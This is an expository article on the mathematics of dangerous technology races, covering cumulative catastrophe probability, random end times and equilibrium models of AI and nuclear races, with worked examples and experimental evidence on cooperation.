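# The cumulative probability of catastrophe in technology races with random end times

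## Technology races and how they end

In a technology race, two or more racers, usually states or firms, compete to be the first to deploy a new technology, because the first to deploy it gains a large advantage over the rest. With some technologies, a deployment can go wrong and cause a disaster that harms every racer. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to work out how likely such races are to end in disaster. The probability depends on how risky each deployment is and how many deployments there are before the race ends.

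The first atomic bomb is a familiar example. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at Berkeley that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to start a chain reaction among nitrogen nuclei and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. But nobody had measured the relevant reactions, so nobody could rule it out experimentally (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The Americans feared that Germany would get a bomb first, and they went ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945. The air did not ignite, but Trinity was one attempt in a longer race, and the same worry returned when the bombs got bigger.

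### What makes it a race, and what makes it dangerous

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) reserves the word "race" for markets where the first inventor earns a substantial premium, so that a firm's payoff jumps depending on whether it finishes just before or just after its rival. Much competition does not meet this definition. The sequencing of the human genome, an example from *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), was a fairly harmless technology race. When Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003.

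In a dangerous technology race, competitors also risk a disaster that would harm them all. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races between states, where such disasters include an unintended nuclear war or terrorists obtaining a weapon of mass destruction. One of its AI examples is a system that analyses intelligence data, wrongly concludes that an attack is imminent and recommends striking first.

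In the model, winning is worth 0 to a racer, a shared disaster is worth −1, and a rival's victory is worth −e, where e, the enmity between the racers, lies between 0 and 1. Because e is below 1, every racer would rather lose than see the disaster happen. The model therefore excludes racers who would prefer a shared disaster to a rival's victory, and who would presumably be much more dangerous.

### Rounds and endings

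It helps to cut the race into rounds. In each round every racer decides whether to make a deployment attempt, meaning that it builds some version of the technology and tries to use it to win. A round can then go three ways:

- Somebody's attempt succeeds, and that racer wins safely.
- Somebody's attempt causes a disaster.
- Nothing is decided, either because nobody tried or because an attempt failed harmlessly, and another round follows.

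A harmless failure might occur when a state attacks with a new weapon that turns out to be useless because of a design flaw. Everyone survives but still wants to win, so the race continues and a later attempt could cause a catastrophe. Without this third outcome, the risk of a race would differ little from the risk of a single attempt.

The race as a whole can end in more ways than a single attempt can:

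- By victory.
- By disaster.
- By mastery, when a racer comes to understand the technology so well that it can deploy it without risk. At the highest knowledge level in Stafford and colleagues' model, an attempt can neither fail nor cause a disaster, so the race ends in a safe victory in that same round. Mastery deserves its own entry because it comes from learning, and the racers go on learning while nobody deploys anything.
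- By an outside event. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, gives her race a final calendar date and labels it "Doomsday". She also offers a milder reading, in which the firms give up on that date because they have become convinced that the invention is infeasible.
- By the racers stopping. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. They keep the profits from what they have already built, and the risk of disaster ends with the last advance.

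In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause development and resume it whenever they like. In their model, a technology that has advanced beyond the available safety measures remains dangerous during a pause.

Racers usually cannot tell when the race will end, and sometimes they cannot tell that a rival has already dropped out. According to Philip Ball's Nautilus article, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, German physicists doubted that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, while the money went to the V-2 rocket. The Americans did not know this. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) think this uncertainty partly explains why speed took priority over safety. They cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he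 known the Germans would fail.

The models treat the end time as random, meaning only that nobody can know it in advance. The racers still influence it, since every attempt might finish the race.

### How dangerous is this attempt, and how dangerous is this race?

People often run these two questions together, and talk of "the risk" of a technology makes it easy to do.

An estimate of the chance that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere could not serve as an estimate for the whole series of nuclear tests. According to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton would let the bomb project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Nautilus reports that Bethe called this nonsense because he considered ignition impossible and saw no probability to estimate. Even if the threshold had been real, it would have covered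 only one explosion of one size. In 1946, Teller and two co-authors wrote a secret report showing that the hot air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, but they made an exception for bombs much larger than those then under consideration. Tests in the following decades included a Soviet device of 50 megatons, compared with 20 kilotons for Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke describe how physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the reactions directly, because the first calculations were too crude to determine whether much larger weapons could ignite the atmosphere.

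The chance that one given deployment attempt causes a disaster is the single-attempt risk. The chance that a disaster occurs at some point before the race ends is the cumulative catastrophe probability, which Stafford and colleagues call "overall disaster risk". To define it exactly, number the rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let T be the round in which the race ends. Let Dₙ equal 1 if a disaster happens in round n, and 0 if not. Then

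P = Pr(Dₙ = 1 for some round n ≤ T).

A disaster ends the race, so it can only happen in the last round. For any race that ends, P is therefore the probability that D equals 1 in round T. A race that never ends has no disaster. T is a random variable that depends on disasters, since a disaster in round 4 makes T equal to 4. So one cannot first determine how long the race will last and then separately work out how dangerous it is.

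Stafford and colleagues define P given how much each racer currently knows and what each racer plans to do. In their model, the single-attempt risk depends only on how well the racer understands the version it deploys, and is the same whether racers make such attempts constantly or never. The two measures can therefore differ greatly. A technology with a high single-attempt risk may produce a fairly safe race if the racers are frightened enough to wait.

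In some models the two measures coincide. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and a higher s slows it down. Only the winner deploys its AI, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − s. Because there is only one attempt, the risk of that attempt is the risk of the race. This makes the model easy to solve, but the model cannot be used to study races in which an attempt fails harmlessly and everybody tries again.

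### Hazard rates, strategies and equilibria

In models that use continuous time instead of rounds, the natural measure of danger is the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If 1,000 identical races each have a hazard rate of 1% a month, about ten end in disaster in the first month, and slightly fewer than ten of the remaining 990 do in the second. The hazard rate stays the same, and the monthly count falls only because fewer races remain.

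A strategy specifies what a racer will do in every situation that might arise. "Deploy next spring" is only an action, but "wait while we are level, and deploy if the rival pulls ahead" is a strategy for a racer that can never pull ahead.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each racer, from which no racer gains by departing alone. Suppose two firms each choose once between waiting and deploying. If both wait, a coin toss decides which of them wins, safely. A firm that deploys alone causes a disaster with probability 0.2 and otherwise wins. If both deploy, a coin toss decides whose attempt counts. Now set enmity at 0.6 and use the scale from above:

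| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | −0.30 | −0.68 |
| Firm deploys | −0.20 | −0.44 |

Each firm does better by deploying, whatever its rival does, so both deploy without being confused or reckless. Each gets −0.44, although each would have gotten −0.30 if both had waited.

With enmity at 0.3 things change. Waiting together is now worth −0.15 to each firm, and breaking ranks is still worth −0.20, so mutual waiting is an equilibrium. But mutual deployment is one too: it gives each firm −0.32, and a firm that switched to waiting would get −0.44. The technology and the firms are the same in both cases, yet the chance of disaster is zero in one equilibrium and 0.2 in the other. A cumulative catastrophe probability therefore describes a race together with a particular equilibrium, and a modeller who finds several has to choose. (Stafford and colleagues report the equilibrium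 with the lowest risk, so their figures are best cases.)

Most models of longer races use a narrower idea, the Markov-perfect equilibrium. "Markov" means that each racer's choice depends only on the current state of the race, such as how much each racer knows, and not on how the race got there. "Wait whenever we are level" meets this condition, but "wait until the rival deploys once, then deploy in every round for ever" does not, because it depends on what the rival did in the past. "Perfect" means that the plan must be the racer's best choice in every state, including states that the race may never reach. This rules out empty threats. For example, a laggard might threaten to deploy something reckless if the leader takes another step, but the threat cannot be part of the equilibrium if the laggard would prefer to hold back once the leader had taken that step.

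Stafford and colleagues chose this kind of equilibrium because it lets them study interventions that change material facts, such as how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is. However, it leaves out grudges, and the fear of a grudge can sometimes keep racers careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also examine equilibria in which history matters, and they show how the threat of a future race can support restraint now.

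### From patent races to shared disasters

Most of these methods come from the economics of patents, where the random event was an invention. In Loury's model, from *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm makes a single investment at the start and then waits for a discovery that arrives at random. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) restates the model so that a firm that invests x makes its discovery by time t with probability 1 − e^(−ρ(x)t), where ρ(x) is the hazard rate of success and rises with the investment. The first firm to succeed takes the patent. In Lee and Wilde's version, from *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980) and described in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022), each firm chooses a rate of effort and bears its cost until the race ends, so its total cost also depends on the random end time. Reinganum then let firms vary their effort over time, and in her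 equilibrium they work harder as the final date approaches.

Doraszelski calls these early models memoryless, because a firm that has searched for ten years without success has the same chance of discovery tomorrow as a newcomer making the same effort. Fudenberg and colleagues objected that such a contest is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead. They let experience raise a firm's chance of discovery, and in a second model they split the research into stages, so that a firm could lead, fall behind or leapfrog its rival. The knowledge levels in Stafford and colleagues' model come from this line of work.

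The patent models had no outcome in which everyone lost at once. A firm could at worst spend its money and win nothing, and the loss to society was largely duplicated research. Armstrong and colleagues added the possibility of a shared disaster to a race with one deployment, and Stafford and colleagues added it to a race with many. This possibility also gives a state a motive that no patent racer has, since it may deploy a technology it does not fully trust because it expects a more careless rival to try if it waits.

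## From the risk of one attempt to the risk of a whole race

Suppose racers will make n deployment attempts unless a disaster stops them first. Each attempt has the same single-attempt risk d, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. An attempt avoids disaster with probability 1 − d. Independent probabilities multiply, so all n attempts avoid it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, and the cumulative catastrophe probability is

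P = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

At d = 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. Multiplying n by d is a good approximation when the result is small, but for a hundred attempts it gives 100% instead of 63%.

A race rarely comes with a known n, because somebody may win it at any point. So let each round contain one attempt and end in disaster with probability d, in a safe victory with probability w, and otherwise in another round with the same odds. (Later sections let the odds change.) If the first round settles nothing, the racers are back where they started and face the same P as before. Therefore

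P = d + (1 − d − w)P, which gives P = d/(d + w).

The same method gives the expected length L. The race lasts at least one round, and with probability 1 − d − w it then starts afresh, so L = 1 + (1 − d − w)L, which gives L = 1/(d + w). The cumulative probability P is therefore dL, the risk per round times the expected number of rounds.

| Disaster per round (d) | Safe victory per round (w) | Expected rounds | Cumulative probability |
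|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10 | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 6.7 | 33% |
| 10% | 80% | 1.1 | 11% |

The top two rows have the same single-attempt risk, yet one race is five times as likely as the other to end in disaster. The odds of disaster against a safe ending are d to w, and rounds that produce neither don't affect them. The same reasoning applies in craps, where a player with a "point" of 4 keeps rolling until either a 4 or a 7 comes up. Of the 36 possible rolls, three make a 4 and six make a 7. The other 27 don't affect the odds, so the player wins with probability 3/(3 + 6), or one third.

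Under this ratio rule, a technology with a higher risk per attempt can have a lower risk over the whole race, so ranking technologies by the risk of one attempt can give the wrong order. In the bottom two rows, the technology with twice the risk per attempt has a third of the risk over the whole race, because its attempts nearly always end it.

Slowing down doesn't help by itself, either. If the racers in the top row made an attempt in only half of the rounds, d would fall to 0.5% and w to 4.5%. The race would last 20 rounds on average, and the cumulative probability of catastrophe would still be 10%. The delay helps only if the racers use it, for example to learn how to make later attempts safer.

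### A race with one deployment

Let f be the probability that an attempt fails harmlessly, so that d + w = 1 − f. Then P = d/(1 − f). The cumulative probability is twice the single-attempt risk if half of all attempts fail harmlessly, and ten times that risk if nine in ten do. When f is zero, the first attempt always ends the race, so the cumulative probability equals the single-attempt risk.

Armstrong and colleagues model this limiting case, and most later work on dangerous races starts from their model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ. A team's score is c − s, where s is its chosen safety level, and the highest score wins. As before, the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The payoffs are 1 for winning safely, 1 − e for a rival's safe victory and 0 for a disaster, where e is enmity. This is the previous section's scale with 1 added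 to each payoff.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most one point. That point will seldom change the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it nearly always will if they range from 0 to 0.1. As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is one in which no team takes precautions and disaster is certain.

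A team that slightly reduces its safety becomes more likely to win. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so it gains es for each unit of extra winning chance. But its own victory also becomes more dangerous, which matters only in the cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium, this loss equals the gain, at a safety level that depends on what the teams know.

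In the no-information case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, which adds esε/μ to its expected payoff, but the added risk of disaster subtracts ε/n. Setting these equal gives s = μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. The disaster risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en.

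With **private information**, each team knows only its own capability x. It chooses a safety level s = x/K, again capped at 1, where K = en − e + 1, so less capable teams take more risk. The disaster risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) when μ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) when μ is at least K.

**Public information.** Everybody knows everything, and the leader bases its safety level on its margin Δ over the runner-up, choosing s = Δ/e, up to 1. For example, if e = 0.8 and the margin is 0.4, the leader sets its safety at 0.5. The runner-up could draw level by cutting its own safety to 0.1, but winning at that level would be worth only 0.1 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.5). So the runner-up has no reason to go lower, and the leader has no reason to give up more safety. Averaged over all possible margins, the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is e or more,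 the risk is that expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

For two teams, these formulas give the following disaster risks:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own strength or their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind.

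It is less clear whether teams should know about each other. Under private information, a dangerous winner must be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. Under public information, one close rival is enough to make the leader cut corners, and the chance of having one falls only in proportion to 1/μ. So secrecy is safer when capability matters a lot, but openness can be safer when capability matters little and enmity is low, as in the fourth row.

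I would be wrong to lean hard on the zeros in the table.

They depend on the assumption that teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was roughly true of AI in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this assumption as a lower bound on what states know, since real states have at least some idea of how to build the technology.

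Adding teams raises the risk under no information and under public information. Under private information, it can raise or lower it. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At μ = 6, the same change lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be a weak one.

Lower enmity always helps in this model, and policy can reduce it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge by every firm to give away a share of its profits if it wins. Suppose firms care only about winning (e = 1), pledge half the prize, and value the donated half nearly as much as if they kept it (an enmity of only 0.2 towards the good causes). They then behave as if their enmity were 0.56. With two firms,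 public information and μ = 1, that cuts the disaster risk from 67% to 45%.

### Who can cause the disaster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the losers cause no harm, however careless they were. That assumption suits a technology that becomes dangerous only when the winner uses it, but not biological weapons research, where any laboratory can leak whether or not it wins the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the anthrax outbreak that a Soviet weapons laboratory caused in the city of Sverdlovsk.

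Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, compare the two assumptions in one model. Say that racer i avoids causing a disaster with probability aᵢ and wins with probability qᵢ. If every racer can independently cause the disaster, the chance of a safe outcome is the product a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ. If only the winner can, that chance is the weighted average q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + … + qₙaₙ.

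The difference can be large. For example, a careful leader might have a 1% risk of causing a disaster and a 75% chance of winning, while a careless laggard has a 20% risk and a 25% chance. If only the winner can cause the disaster, the total risk is 5.75%. If both can, it is 20.8%, and making the leader perfectly safe would only lower it to 20%. When all racers are equally risky, the product rule gives the same formula as before, 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, but n is the number of racers instead of the number of attempts over time. When several racers can make attempts in the same round, the d in d/(d + w) must be the risk of the whole round.

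Policy advice also depends on whether only the winner or every racer can cause a disaster. In Jensen and colleagues' model, racers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and a government or cloud provider can offer one of them a discount. A parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The stronger racer is the one better at turning computing power into performance. If only the winner can cause a disaster, giving the discount to the stronger racer is better than giving it to the weaker one whenever θ is above −1, which covers every case except those where performance strongly helps safety. If every racer can cause a disaster, giving it to the stronger racer is worse when θ is low. The discount widens the gap between the racers, and the weaker one reduces safety to keep up, which adds the same risk whether it wins or loses.

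Something similar happens when racers disagree about how hard safety is. If only the winner matters and the disagreement is large enough, it is better to subsidise the racer who thinks safety is hard. This no longer holds in general when everybody's risk counts. (Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computing equilibria for many parameter values. They did not prove them.)

Emery-Xu and colleagues try a compromise in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's. When γ falls below 1, a racer's precautions do less to protect its own victory, so it takes fewer. In their no-information case, equilibrium safety is multiplied by 1 − e(1 − γ), where e is enmity, provided safety was below the maximum at γ = 1. At enmity 0.9 and equal weights, racers choose 55% of the safety they would have chosen if only the winner's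 level mattered.

### Luck, market size and the option to pause

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, their model approaches the earlier one.

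Luck mostly makes races safer, because cutting corners helps less when the better performer often loses anyway. It also changes the result about information. In the simulations at enmity 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer because weak states find out that they are far behind and stop taking risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its missile production without showing it, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, so the Americans rushed. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. In the space race, by contrast, Sputnik was public proof that a close rival had moved ahead, and the Americans rushed again. These cases fit the model well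 enough, but the paper gives only one for each combination of gap and secrecy, which is too few to test the model.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer in small markets and more dangerous in large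 ones.

In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and pausing, with none. Let C be the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little luck, their formulas give these results:

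- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on trust.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

Doubling their measure of uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, which fits the conclusion of Emery-Xu and colleagues that luck encourages caution. Roussel and colleagues present values of C above 1 as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, but a winner-takes-all race with cost C is equivalent to a race with enmity e = 1/(1 + C). The original thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 therefore correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. The new results come from the all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing, and from luck.

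### What a single deployment leaves out

The 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model comes from expert surveys, including one that found a cumulative 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. Such estimates concern overall outcomes, so they are closer to a cumulative probability than to the risk of one attempt. The two are the same in a one-shot model, but they can differ greatly in a longer race. If each attempt carried a 15% risk of disaster and a 15% chance of a safe victory, the cumulative risk of disaster would be 50%.

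A one-shot model also fixes w at 1 − d. Any cut in the risk of the attempt then cuts the risk of the race by the same amount, so the ratio rule adds nothing. Such a model also cannot include a loser who carries on. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that lost the race might still build its own superintelligence, which would add another chance of disaster after the race has ended in the model.

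Conditions also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a rise in decisiveness during the race and suggest a dynamic model as a next step. Jensen and colleagues also suggest modeling play over several periods in future work.

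Putting a one-shot model's disaster risk into d/(d + w) assumes that the racers would behave the same way if they expected more rounds. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk, and 60% of real attempts would fail harmlessly. Then d is 10%, w is 30% and the total risk is 25%. But the racers would probably behave differently in a longer race. Losing a round would be less final, which is a reason to be more careful. But if a later disaster is likely anyway, a racer has less to lose from causing one now. Finding out which effect is stronger requires a model in which the racers choose d and w in a race that can go on.

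## What a random end time does to the total

To see what a random end time does by itself, suppose first that the racers cannot influence it. A war might finish, for example, or a government might cut off the money. Let N be the number of deployment attempts that the race would contain if no disaster cut it short. (T, the round in which the race really ends, can be smaller.) With a constant single-attempt risk d, averaging the earlier formula 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ over all possible lengths gives the cumulative catastrophe probability:

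P = 1 − E[(1 − d)^N],

where E stands for the expected value. Mathematicians call E[z^N] the probability generating function of N, and they have worked it out for most common distributions. For instance, if the race has a chance q of ending after each round that passes without disaster, the generating function is qz/(1 − (1 − q)z). Setting z = 1 − d gives P = d/(d + q − dq). This is the earlier ratio d/(d + w), with w = (1 − d)q.

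### Why the average length overstates the risk

If d and q are both 20%, N averages five and the formula gives a total of 55.6%. A race of exactly five rounds has a total of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%. Both races have the same average length and risk per attempt, but the random end lowers the total by almost 12 percentage points.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the race has one attempt or nine, which again averages five. The short race avoids disaster 80% of the time and the long one 13% of the time, for an average of 47%. A fixed race of five attempts avoids it 33% of the time. Shortening the race from five attempts to one removes more risk than lengthening it from five to nine adds, because many of the long races have already ended in disaster by the fifth attempt. This happens because (1 − d)ⁿ is a convex function of n, so it falls more slowly as n grows. By Jensen's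 inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. So when the risk per attempt is constant, a random end can never give a higher total risk than a fixed end with the same mean.

In continuous time, let h be the hazard rate of catastrophe and r the end rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that the race ends for a reason other than catastrophe. If both are constant, the total probability of catastrophe is h/(h + r). If the race instead stops at exactly the mean end time, 1/r, the total is 1 − e^(−h/r).

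| Hazard rate ÷ end rate | Random end | Fixed end, same mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 63.2% |
| 2.5 | 71.4% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 99.995% |

The gap is negligible when the total is small, and it peaks at about 20 percentage points when the hazard rate is around 2.5 times the end rate. More lopsided distributions can produce a larger gap. If 99% of races have a single attempt and 1% have 401, the mean is still five, but at d = 20% the total is 20.8%, barely above the risk of one attempt.

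This comparison holds the mean length of the race fixed. It is mainly useful as a warning to forecasters that putting an average length into 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ overstates the probability of catastrophe when the end time is random. It does not show that being ignorant of the end date makes anyone safer.

Reliability engineers meet the same convexity when they are unsure how often a safety system fails. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, show that using the mean of such an uncertain parameter gives a pessimistic prediction, and that more uncertainty around the same mean can give higher reliability. Economists meet it in discounting. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) notes that anyone who discounts the future in the standard way should prefer a reward on a random date to the same reward on the average date. (Few people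 consistently do. In one experiment that the paper cites, only 2.9% of subjects preferred the random date in all five of their choices.)

### When the danger grows as the race goes on

So far, the risk per attempt has been constant. If instead the first ten rounds are harmless and the eleventh is always fatal, a race of exactly nine rounds carries no risk. A race with a constant 1/9 chance of ending after each round also lasts nine rounds on average, but it has a (8/9)¹⁰, or about 31%, chance of reaching the eleventh round and ending in catastrophe.

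A random end time can raise or lower the total probability of catastrophe, depending on where the average length falls relative to the dangerous rounds. If only the eleventh round is fatal, a race of exactly eleven rounds always ends in disaster, but a race of random length averaging eleven rounds does so only 39% of the time.

A more gradual increase can have the same effect. In the last two rows below, the risk is 1% in the first round, 2% in the second, and so on.

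| Risk in successive rounds | Average length | Fixed end | Random end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 5 | 67.2% | 55.6% |
| None for ten rounds, then certain | 9 | 0% | 31% |
| None for ten rounds, then certain | 11 | 100% | 39% |
| 1%, 2%, 3%, … | 5 | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| 1%, 2%, 3%, … | 15 | 71.8% | 50.2% |

Let dₙ be the risk of disaster in round n, given that the race reaches that round. A random end cannot raise the total if, seen from the start, disaster is no more likely in any round than in the one before. This requires dₙ₊₁ ≤ dₙ/(1 − dₙ) in every round. A risk of 20% can therefore rise to 25% in the next round, but a risk of 1% can rise only to 1.01%. In continuous time, the derivative of the hazard rate cannot exceed the square of the hazard rate. A falling hazard always meets the condition, so if racers learn to make each attempt safer than the last, using the average length still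 overstates the total.

When the hazard starts low and climbs, the condition fails early on, and the total depends on the whole distribution of N. In the fourth row, using the average length would underestimate the probability of catastrophe, because most of it comes from the minority of long races.

The risk can also be pictured as a hidden threshold that triggers disaster when the race crosses it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh point out that a constant hazard corresponds to an exponentially distributed threshold, which is most likely to lie close to the start. If the threshold is probably far off, a fairly short race of fixed length will usually stop before reaching it, but a random end time will let some races run long enough to cross it.

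### Surviving so far

A race with a constant chance of ending is memoryless, so a racer who has survived so far should not conclude that the remaining risk has fallen. With d and q both at 20%, the risk of eventual disaster is 55.6% before the first round and still 55.6% for any race running after the tenth. Of 10,000 such races, about 115 get that far, and about 64 of those end in disaster.

In a race of exactly five rounds, by contrast, the remaining risk falls with each safe round, from 67.2% at the start to 59.0%, 48.8%, 36.0% and finally 20%. The fixed race is riskier than the random one at the start, but after two safe rounds it has less risk remaining.

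Real races may have stretches of both kinds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) guaranteed their laboratory players five rounds, then introduced a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

If nobody knows the chance of ending, surviving more rounds can raise the estimate of the risk still ahead. Suppose that d is 5% and that a race is equally likely to be a short one, with a 50% chance of ending after each safe round, or a long one, with a 5% chance. The short race has a total risk of 9.5% and the long one 51.3%, so the overall risk at the start is about 30%. After five rounds with neither a catastrophe nor a safe end, the race is 96% likely to be a long one, and the risk still ahead has risen to about 50%. Each round is as dangerous as before, but the racers have learned that they probably have many more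 rounds to get through.

### How an unknown last round can restrain racers

So far the racers have behaved the same way whether or not they knew when the race would end, but a known last round gives them a reason to behave worse.

The two firms in the earlier example have an enmity of 0.6, and each gets −0.30 if both wait, −0.44 if both deploy and −0.20 if it alone deploys. In the repeated version, they face this choice once in every product generation, and each adds up its payoffs. A disaster is costly but leaves both in business.

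If both rivals know that the fifth generation is the last, both will deploy in it, because neither can be punished in a later one. Restraint in the fourth is therefore pointless, because the other side will deploy in the fifth anyway. The same reasoning applies to the third generation, the second and the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and in theory it would rule out restraint in a game of five hundred generations too.

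Now suppose that another generation follows with probability δ each time, and that each firm waits until its rival deploys, then deploys in every later generation. A firm that breaks this truce gains 0.10 immediately and loses 0.14 in each later generation. The expected number of later generations is δ/(1 − δ), so a firm does not gain by breaking the truce if 0.14 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 0.10, which means δ must be at least about 42%. A random end works like a discount factor here, because a firm that expected the game to last for ever, but valued each generation's payoffs at only δ times those of the one before, would do the same calculation.

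A random end time can greatly reduce the total probability of catastrophe. With exactly five generations, the firms deploy every time and the chance of at least one disaster is 67.2%. With a random end and δ = 80%, the race still lasts five generations on average, but the chance is zero if the truce holds and 55.6% if the firms deploy anyway.

The firms may well deploy anyway, since mutual deployment is an equilibrium at every value of δ. A firm that waits also risks being the only one waiting. Suppose it believes that its rival will either keep the truce or always deploy. It should then wait if it thinks the rival is at least 34% likely to keep the truce when δ = 80%, or at least 86% likely when δ = 50%.

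Experiments support much of this. They typically have pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the firms' choice, with cooperating corresponding to waiting. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games of exactly four rounds with games that had a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, which also average four rounds. In the first round, 46.2% of players cooperated when the end was random, against 34.6% when it was fixed. In the fourth round, the figures were 34.6% and 10.6%. The difference is unlikely to come from people overestimating how long random games last, because when Dal Bó asked people to estimate the length, 92.7% gave the correct number or a lower one.

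*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 studies with 2,415 subjects. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round where cooperation could last in theory, compared with 14% where it could not. Cooperation was common only where it was worthwhile even for players with considerable doubts about their partners. The survey also reports an exception, a public-goods experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which a random end did not raise contributions, although contributions fell more steeply towards a known end.

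Complete unravelling is rare, too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives a human cooperation rate of 10 to 20% in the last round of such games. AI models also played ten-round games in the study, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten.

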